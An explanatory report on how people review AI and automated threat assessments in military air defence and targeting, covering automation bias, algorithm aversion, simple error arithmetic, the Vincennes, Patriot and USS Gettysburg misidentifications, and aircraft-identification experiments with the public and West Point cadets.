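# Human judgement of AI threat assessments and targeting recommendations in the military

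## What the person checking an AI threat assessment decides

Military decision-support systems are programs that give a person information, a classification or a recommendation and leave the decision to that person. Armed forces have used them for decades, notably in air defence. The older ones follow fixed rules, so a program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in large sets of data and nobody writes down the rule that turns a drone image into the label "military vehicle". *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts the newer systems into those that collect and display past data, those that make predictions, such as how an adversary will move, and those that recommend a course of action. One product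 may do all three. The best-known systems include the Maven Smart System, used by American targeting staffs, and Lavender and Gospel, which Israeli forces have reportedly used in Gaza.

Such software often produces a threat assessment, a judgement of whether a detected person, vehicle, aircraft or site is hostile and how dangerous it is. A human then reviews the assessment. What the review involves depends on when it happens in the process and what the reviewer can see besides the recommendation.

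### From sensor to approval

The path from detection to firing is shortest in air defence. A radar picks up an object, and software joins the successive returns into a "track" on the operator's screen. The operator or the software then labels the track friend, unknown or hostile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Navy's Aegis system with the US Army's Patriot, which divide this work between person and machine in nearly the same way. In manual identification, operators weigh the track's location, speed and electronic emissions, and its reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. In automatic identification, the software assigns the label from much the same data. In semi-automatic engagement, the software also picks out the threatening tracks, but a person has to fire. In automatic engagement,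 the system fires at whatever meets preset criteria unless a person stops it, so that mode is no longer decision support. However, the paper cites a researcher's view that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Attacks on ground targets usually involve more people. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, distinguishes deliberate targeting, for targets found in time to be included in a plan, from dynamic targeting, for targets found too late. In both, intelligence staff analyse the adversary, operators contribute combat experience, and military lawyers interpret the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when and how its members may use force. A deliberate strike in the American system runs roughly as follows.

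| Step | What software may supply | Who reviews | What they have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and classification | A marked object in drone video, with a label | Imagery and other intelligence analysts | Is the label right? |
| Target nomination: putting a person, object or place forward as a candidate for attack | A candidate, with linked data | Analysts and targeting specialists | What does it do for the enemy, and how strong is the evidence? |
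| Vetting | A digest of that evidence | Intelligence agencies, if the commander asks them | Have the nominators misread its function? |
| Validation | A check against lists of protected sites | A board or similar body | Does it fit the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement? |
| Collateral damage estimate: the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects | A proposed weapon and a predicted effect | Trained and certified staff | How much harm should the commander expect? |
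| Approval | A ranked list or a recommended strike | The commander or a delegate | Should this attack go ahead? |

Vetting is optional because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The commander does not have to follow its results. Targeting staff condense each target's folder into a short brief, so a commander who doubts the original detection has to ask for the video or intercepts behind it. The same questions apply in dynamic targeting, but many of the steps happen in parallel. If one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may go through a much shorter approval process between finding a target and hitting it.

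### Identity, intent and permission to use force

Reviewers do three jobs, and software helps more with some than with others. One is to identify the object, for example as an airliner, a fighter or a pickup truck. Another is to judge its intent, meaning what it is doing or about to do. The third is to decide whether to approve attacking it here and now, given the rules and the expected harm.

Correctly identifying a target may not establish intent. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can perceive, from its functional ones, meaning what it does and how it serves the enemy. It warns that functional characteristics are often hard to establish because nobody can observe them directly, and that conclusions about them can involve speculation. An image classifier identifies physical characteristics. It may correctly detect antennas on a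 building's roof but give the reviewer little information about who works there.

The way experienced air-defence crews judge threat also has a weakness, because they seem to keep their first guess about an aircraft even when new data conflict with it. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies of US Navy personnel who had on average three and a half years of air-defence experience at sea. The studies identified 18 cues, of which participants typically used 6 to 13 on a given aircraft. Six mattered most: the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a civil airlane and radar signature. Participants first guessed what kind of aircraft they had, then gave it a lower threat rating if it behaved as they expected that kind to. One conflicting item among the six main cues was often enough to change the rating, but the paper reports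 no sign that anyone replaced their first guess with a different one. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, participants explained the data in a way that fitted their first guess.

The crews in the Navy studies made the first guess themselves, whereas a decision-support system that displays a label gives reviewers that guess. If reviewers treat the label as they treat their own hunch, they will interpret later cues to fit it. The studies did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to care about when the label appears.

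Approving a strike is a separate decision from identifying the target or judging it hostile. A commander may refuse to strike a correctly identified, clearly hostile target because a family lives next door, or because another hour of watching would improve the evidence. Whoever decides also has duties under the law of armed conflict. A rejected recommendation therefore does not prove that the reviewer found a mistake in it.

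### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as firing on an airliner because the software labelled it hostile. An omission error is failing to notice something or act on it because the system gave no alert. Omission errors are probably harder to investigate, since there is no recommendation to re-examine.

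The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice more than its accuracy warrants. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes two relevant experiments. Dzindolet and colleagues asked people whether a photograph contained a camouflaged soldier, then showed them a decision aid's answer. Participants preferred their own judgement even though the aid was more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who saw an algorithm make a forecasting mistake lost more trust than people who saw a human make the same mistake.

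Calibrated reliance, which lies between these faults, means following advice to the degree that its accuracy in the situation justifies. A classifier that does well over open desert, for example, may do badly over a crowded town. Researchers have good measures of reliance but poorer ones of calibration. For yes-or-no judgements they often use the reversal rate, the share of cases in which people change their first judgement after receiving advice that disagrees with it. For quantities they use the weight of advice, (B − A)/(R − A), where A is the first estimate, R the recommendation and B the final estimate. An analyst who counts 40 vehicles, sees a machine count of 60 and settles on 46 has given the advice a weight of 0.3, which is about the average Love and colleagues report from earlier studies. That weight is too high if the adviser is guessing and too low if it is nearly always right.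 In their own experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of colours in a display, and the most common strategy was to average the first estimate and the advice, which is not possible when the decision is whether to fire.

A reviewer's decision should depend on checking the recommendation against evidence that does not come from the recommendation itself. Watching the raw video or trying to contact the aircraft by radio counts as such a check, but rereading the confidence score does not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal-detection task in which people must detect the relevant cues and then interpret them. A diligent reviewer can therefore fail because the screen never showed the relevant cue.

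### What an approval leaves unknown

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything unread agrees with the system 100 times, while a perfect reviewer agrees 90 times. A reviewer who rejects ten at random also agrees 90 times, but on average rejects nine good recommendations and approves nine bad ones, making 18 wrong decisions. An auditor cannot distinguish the last two reviewers by approval rate without also knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in war auditors often learn that late or never.

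Nadibaidze and colleagues report the worry that human decision-makers will become "rubber stamps", particularly when events move fast. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. Civilian experiments with known right answers show that overall accuracy can mask this problem. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by software agents. On questions that the Sonnet language model got wrong, panels of three were right 36.7% of the time without the model's help and 20.6% of the time when they saw candidate answers from it. On questions the model got right, seeing its answers raised accuracy by 7.3 points, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to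 61.7%.

That comparison is only observational, and Shi and colleagues sorted the questions by the answers the model gave on its own, which could differ from the advice the rater saw. But a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%, appeared with a different method of assistance built on the Gemini model.

People may also notice an error without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, planted errors among the ratings that experts had to verify. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of instances when the AI was wrong, slightly more than the 17% when it was right.

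### The error of the person and the system together

Three numbers are enough for a first estimate of whether review helps. Let *e* be the probability that the advice is wrong, *c* the probability that the reviewer catches wrong advice, and *f* the probability that the reviewer overturns right advice. Then

final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts wrong advice that the reviewer accepts, and the second counts correct advice that the reviewer overturns. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors and overturns 5% of its correct advice, then accepted wrong advice makes up 0.10 × 0.70, or 7% of all cases. Overturned correct advice adds 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The total is 11.5%, worse than the system's 10% alone. If the same reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the total falls to 4% plus 4.5%, or 8.5%, which is better than the system alone.

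Review lowers the error rate only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a system that errs 10% of the time, the ratio has to exceed nine, so a reviewer who overturns 5% of good advice must catch more than 45% of the bad. The experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of bad advice and overturned 10% of good advice, would fall well short, although rates from teaching videos may not apply to radar tracks. The required ratio rises as the system improves. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who overturns 5% of good advice adds more errors than they remove, even if they catch every mistake. Kahn gives an example where the US Navy has reached the same conclusion about human correction. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely.

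*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related formula that starts from the person's accuracy before any advice. The paper pools over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Putting the paper's averages through the formula gives a catch rate of about 45% and an overturn rate of about 18%. The final error rate is then about 26%, compared with 23% for the AI alone. People in these datasets were good at resisting bad advice, but they lost more accuracy by resisting good advice, which was far more common.

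Telling reviewers to be suspicious will tend to raise *c* and *f* together. To raise *c* alone, reviewers must get better at telling right advice from wrong, and Berger and colleagues find that people do this poorly. They also tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. This beat ordinary advice by about 4.5 percentage points, but it did less well when the AI was wrong. In those cases the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, because people judging the same blurred picture alone often made the same mistake as the AI.

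The formula assumes there are only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong one gives the right one. But someone who changes a neutral aircraft's label from "hostile" to "friendly" replaces one wrong answer with another. The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, though fatigue or a shorter deadline could change both.

### When real threats are rare

The error rate *e* depends on which outputs the reviewer sees. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and a detector flags 95% of hostile tracks (its sensitivity) and 5% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). On average, it will flag 9.5 of the hostile tracks and 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones, so about 16% of its 59 alarms will be true.

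This detector misclassifies 5% of the 1,000 tracks, but 84% of its alarms are false. It is almost never wrong about the tracks it leaves unflagged. An operator who has heard only that the system is "95% accurate" will probably trust its alarms far too much. Even a reviewer who dismisses 60% of the false alarms and only 5% of the true ones will confirm about 20 harmless tracks along with 9 hostile ones. If 200 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, the same detector would be right in about 83% of its alarms, and operators would be justified in relying on them much more.

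Repeated false alarms also wear on the people who answer them. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that earlier studies often found false alarms more damaging than misses to human performance and to trust in the automation. It adds that most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, and that one comparison of easy errors found similar effects on trust from false alarms and misses. If operators do learn to dismiss alarms, they will overturn a larger share of the few that are real.

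A single error rate also combines mistakes that harm different people. Suppose all 100 recommendations in the earlier example are nominations for attack. The reviewer who catches 30% of the errors cuts the number of attacks on harmless people or places from 10 to 7, but also rejects 4.5 valid targets. The total error goes up, but many commanders would still prefer this result, because they can often attack a depot later. A ship's crew that fails to recognise an incoming missile can't correct the mistake later. Liebhaber and Feher trace the US Navy's interest in decision support to two disasters, one caused by a missed threat and the other by a false alarm. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark failed to recognise an Iraqi jet as a threat, and its attack killed 37 sailors. A year later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing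 nearly 300 people.

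## Two air-defence errors: Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. The ship's Aegis system and Patriot were both rule-based and predate the use of machine learning for this work. Their crews had minutes at most to decide whether a label on a screen was right, a problem that newer software also poses.

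### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry, which had unusually good evidence because the ship's computers had recorded what they tracked. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) compared those recordings with the crew's testimony.

The Vincennes had been firing on Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked a timetable of commercial flights, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

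The more damaging label came from separate equipment that displayed IFF replies from an area the operator selected. The area did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor selected the departing airliner and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still picking up replies from the airfield after the airliner had left. It showed a military reply, Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground and reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on a large shared screen.

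The crew then told the regional task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and that they intended to fire at 20 miles. The commander agreed, provided they warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification himself. At about the same time, an officer on the Vincennes jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

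Rogers did not fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because nobody had detected a fighter's radar emissions. But in the last minute, the tactical information coordinator, who was following the aircraft on his console, began reporting that it was losing altitude. Rogers gave the order to fire when it was about ten miles away. The airliner was still climbing when the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard.

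### Which data were right

The inquiry only partly supports some later accounts, which say the crew rejected a correct answer from a machine. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off and that the crew failed to recognise the information. The inquiry confirms that the aircraft was climbing, but not that Aegis identified it as civilian.

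| | What the recordings show | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to about 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Falling, and several operators later remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | Rising from 232 to 385 knots | Rising, and 445 knots in the ship's report after the attack |
| IFF reply | Mode III code 6760 throughout | Mode II code 1100, as used by Iranian F-14s |
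| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre line | Off the line that airliners normally followed |
| Type of aircraft | None given | F-14 |

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one by its radar return. An airliner would send a Mode III reply, but military aircraft could send one too, and American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft do so. The recordings fit a climbing airliner much better than a diving attacker, but no display on the ship identified the aircraft as an airliner.

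This makes the case weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Nobody appears to have looked at the correct altitude and decided that the computer was wrong. The captain's chief air-warfare adviser had the altitude on the console in front of him but did not look at it. He told investigators that he had worked with the people making the reports, thought them reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". The F-14 label, meanwhile, began with a misleading equipment reading that the crew trusted too much.

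Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had taken his tactical information only from the ship's command and decision system. That system recorded no Mode II reply from the airliner and showed it climbing throughout.

### Expectation and the gunfight

Rogers gave the inquiry more than a dozen reasons for judging the aircraft hostile. Two of them, the reported descent and the Mode II reply, were wrong. Most of the others were true but did little to separate an airliner from an attacker. Speed, for example, was little help because Airbuses normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. The aircraft was flying towards the ship, as any aircraft on that route to Dubai would have been. It sent out no detectable radar signal, which would also be true of an F-14 with its radar switched off. It did not respond to radio warnings, but Fogarty thought the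 pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

The crew's recent experience also pointed towards a fighter. In the month before the accident, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. A sailor who learned from these encounters would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. Intelligence warnings about the 4 July weekend and the recent move of F-14s to Bandar Abbas strengthened that expectation. But the challenges were a poor guide to how often an aircraft on a published air route was a threat, because at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in one week that July, and ships had no reason to challenge most of them.

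The displays did little to correct it. The large screens showed course, speed and identity, but live altitude appeared only in the text readout on individual consoles. Rogers did not normally use his readout, and he had his large screen set to show the gunboats. His adviser's screen drew the airway as a single line, slightly off the true centre, without showing that it was 20 miles wide, so an aircraft well inside the corridor could look as if it had strayed.

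Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointing at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. The information coordinator feared that the others would forget the aircraft, so he repeated his warnings in every gap on a crowded voice circuit and was reportedly yelling towards the end.

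Navy medical officers suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it after the event and had no way to test it. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake. The distance to the aircraft was falling, and the coordinator may have swapped the distance and altitude figures, or read out distances that others took for altitudes. Three other people in the control room supported his account of a descent. Their memories are not strong evidence, because the figure of 7,800 feet matches the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

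The mistake then passed up the chain of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts the inquiry's findings with Crowe's first public account, in which the aircraft was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor.

The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude error had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this, arguing that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that the crew assumed to be hostile, and that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked at that distance. Crist censured the air-warfare adviser for failing to check what he passed on, but the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.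 Crowe thought nobody can double-check every piece of data in a battle, though he also wrote that senior air-warfare officers should confirm reports that change the picture just before firing. These positions are compatible if officers check only the few facts that could reverse the decision, such as the altitude, which the adviser could have read from a console in a second or two.

The Vincennes crew could have reached a different conclusion from the available data. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and nobody had detected a fighter's radar. Some of his crew thought it was an airliner, and there was shouting in the control room about a commercial aircraft. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the Vincennes crew, because the Sides was about 18 miles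 away and the aircraft was not heading for it.

### What changed after 1988

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action, but he asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to look for a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also wanted crews to practise against drones that flew like airliners, transmitted the right codes and stayed close to simulated attackers. Crowe added that the displays should separate crucial information from the rest and might show clearly whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the inquiry would lead to modified displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators.

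Fogarty also called for research into stress on the crews of highly computerised warships, and Crist suggested that battle simulations should measure how people perform under peak load. In 1990 the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. It studied warship teams in simulated encounters with ambiguous contacts, and developed training methods and prototype displays. The same concern led to later Navy studies, in which experienced crews explained away data that conflicted with their first guess about an aircraft.

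### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot errors began with the computer's classification of the aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

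The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. The software's criteria for this kind of missile were broad, covering weapons from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. It also found that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. In the F/A-18 case, the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

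Kahn and colleagues summarise a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board described a chain of failures by people and machines, and judged Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software badly suited to the mission. Almost all the aircraft over Iraq belonged to the coalition, so even a low rate of misclassification would put friendly crews in danger. The board also found that the Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster. But in some incidents Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track.

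Whether this was automation bias depends on what other evidence the crews had or could easily have consulted. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which people do not consult readily available evidence that the machine's advice is wrong, from a strong form, in which they know of such evidence and follow the advice anyway. By their definition, an error is not automation bias if no such evidence was readily available. Drawing on an earlier paper by Mary Cummings, they report that the Patriot operators had noticed incorrect displays and still acted on the system's classifications, which would come close to the strong form.

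The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado are a harder case. They did try an independent check, and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the classification. Their battery also lacked its own data link to headquarters. They may have known that Patriot made mistakes without any sign that this was one of them. A crew can't work out which alarm to dismiss from a general warning that the system is unreliable, and dismissing a real missile would probably kill them.

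The Vincennes's computers held accurate measurements, which the crew misread or never looked at, whereas the Patriot crews in Iraq accepted classifications that were wrong. Telling the Vincennes crew to trust their computers more might have saved the airliner, but the same instruction would have made the Patriot crews more likely to fire.

### How the Army and the Navy ran similar systems

Kahn and colleagues argue that Patriot and Aegis have nearly identical modes but that the Army and the Navy trained people to use them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said that Army training relied on rote drills and gave operators too little practice in judgement. The system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to confidence in Patriot. As a result, operators leaned towards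 firing early and trusting the system without question.

In the Navy, several officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even while an automatic mode is running. A 1991 training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and tells crews to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that does not reply. If time is short, however, it tells them to assume the contact is an enemy. A crew following the manual can therefore still fire on a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, despite its warning about the equipment.

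The comparison shows that the same mode can work differently in practice depending on the organisation using it. It can't show which approach is safer, because it rests on a few accidents 15 years apart, in different wars and involving different threats. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned. The Army also had good reason to prefer automation, because a battery that pauses to deliberate over every ballistic missile will sometimes fire too late.

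### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Navy's emphasis on human judgement did not prevent another misidentification. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived, and the missile fired at the second narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the investigation, reports that the Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

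The ship's displays labelled the Super Hornets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the control-room team believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired such missiles and drones at the strike group that night. The Gettysburg's crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. As in 1988, the system gave no identity rather than a wrong one, and people assumed they were seeing the threat they expected.

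The gap came partly from faulty equipment. The Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly, and so had Link 16, the network aircraft and ships use to share their positions. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on duty did not know the IFF was not working. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the control room was changing shifts, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and an early-warning aircraft's radar had malfunctioned. One cause the investigation named was an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

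That belief affects how strongly a missing IFF reply suggests a threat. Suppose a crew gives an unknown contact a 20% chance of being hostile, and enemy missiles never reply to an IFF query. If working equipment misses 2% of friendly replies, the lack of a reply raises the chance of a threat to about 93%. If a fault makes the equipment miss 90% of friendly replies, the chance rises only to about 22%. A crew that wrongly believed its equipment was working could reason correctly and still badly overestimate the threat. To judge how far to rely on the equipment, the crew needed to know its condition that night, not just its normal accuracy.

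The investigation still judged the captain's decision wrong, given all the information available to him. It found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes the finding that the decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent". The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

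U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two. Its crew had not helped plan that night's strikes and did not understand when the aircraft would return. The summary leaves out the IFF and Link 16 faults.

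Outside checks were slow as well. A military lawyer with the strike group noticed signs that the targets were friendly, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute.

Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

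## Identifying aircraft with AI advice: the public and West Point cadets

Experiments can show how often people follow wrong advice or reject right advice, because the researchers know the correct answer and control the advice. An accident investigation can't, because it starts from a decision that went wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran an experiment in which 9,000 members of the public in nine countries did an aircraft-identification task. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers, and compared them with people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

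The later study concludes that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The cadets did follow wrong advice less often, but the finding about aversion probably results from how the researchers counted.

### How the task works

Participants look at a picture of an aircraft and decide whether it belongs to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They go by three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They begin with five practice pictures, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and learn after each one whether they were right. Ten main trials follow, which run like this:

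1. The participant gets 10 or 7 seconds to judge a partly obscured aircraft and answers "friendly" or "enemy".
2. A message gives a recommendation from a team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". It adds that this adviser has "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, or is still in testing.
3. The screen reminds the participant of the first answer, and the participant keeps it or switches.

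In about one in nine trials, the message instead says that the team could not make contact, and the participant's first answer is final. The first five trials are easier. In the last five, one of the three features may be completely hidden, so even a careful participant can't always work out the answer.

Because participants answer before they see the advice, the researchers can tell who changed their mind. But many military displays show the software's label from the start. People who have already committed to an answer may also defend it more than people who have not. Judging by the example screen in the West Point paper's supplement, participants had to decide whether to switch without seeing the picture again, so they could check the advice only against their memory.

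The study used no actual AI system. The researchers wrote the recommendations and chose at random whether each one was right, regardless of how much testing the message described. The advice was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Participants did not know this, and they got feedback only during practice.

This makes it hard to say what calibrated reliance would have been. The advice deserved no weight given its real accuracy, but someone who reads that an algorithm has been extensively tested can reasonably expect it to do better than chance. The experiment shows how people respond to a description of an adviser, but it can't show whether they learn how accurate an adviser is and adjust.

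### Knowledge of AI among the public

Polling firms ran the first survey in 2022 in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, with about 1,000 adults in each country. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only urban adults. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice.

Participants switched their answers more often on the harder trials, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. This is weak evidence about time pressure, because the difficulty setting also changed how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the harder trials always came last. Describing the AI as well tested increased switching by only about 1.7 points. Of the four advisers, participants followed the well-tested human analyst most often, but when the adviser was still in testing, they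 followed the AI more often than the human. Participants who got every practice picture right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

The study's best-known result concerns knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn gave each person an "AI background" score based on two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or learned about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products. They expected people with the lowest scores to be wary of AI, people in the middle to rely on it too much, and people with the highest scores to strike a balance. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. The results roughly fit this pattern. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for the lowest scores, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for the highest.

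This curve measures switching, which is not the same as automation bias, because a participant who corrects a mistake on good advice counts the same as one who abandons a right answer on bad advice. There is also no reason to treat the 16% as the right amount of reliance. The advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, so anyone who could do the task better than chance would have done best by never switching.

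The high end of the curve is also based on very few people, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got both quiz questions right. The statistical model adds 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*² to the log-odds of switching, where *x* is the background score. Starting from 20% at a score of zero, this formula gives 16% only at a score of 1.0, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, where it gives about 19%. If the published 16% does refer to a score of 1.0, the most knowledgeable people in the survey switched about as often as the least knowledgeable. In that case, the curve rises only about five percentage points before falling back, and knowledge explains very little of who switches.

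One analysis in the paper's appendix comes closer to measuring good judgement by counting only switches that corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of corrections among these switches rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This may mean that people who know more about AI are better at spotting when it is wrong. But the measure leaves out people who refused good advice, and it depends on how often people's first answers were wrong. If someone's first answers are right 40% of the time, 60% of their switches will be corrections even if they switch at random.

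Attitudes to AI may matter as much as knowledge, and the two were correlated in this survey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. People were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if they viewed AI more favourably or if making a correction took extra effort. A course that teaches people about AI and also makes them more enthusiastic about it could therefore increase or decrease their reliance on it.

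### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course at West Point emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points for completing the survey. Of those invited, 236 (45%) completed it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

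The cadets scored higher than the public on AI background, averaging 0.41 against 0.25. They were also more enthusiastic about what AI could do, but less convinced that it is accurate. Among the public, the share who thought AI was more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while among cadets it was 7 points smaller.

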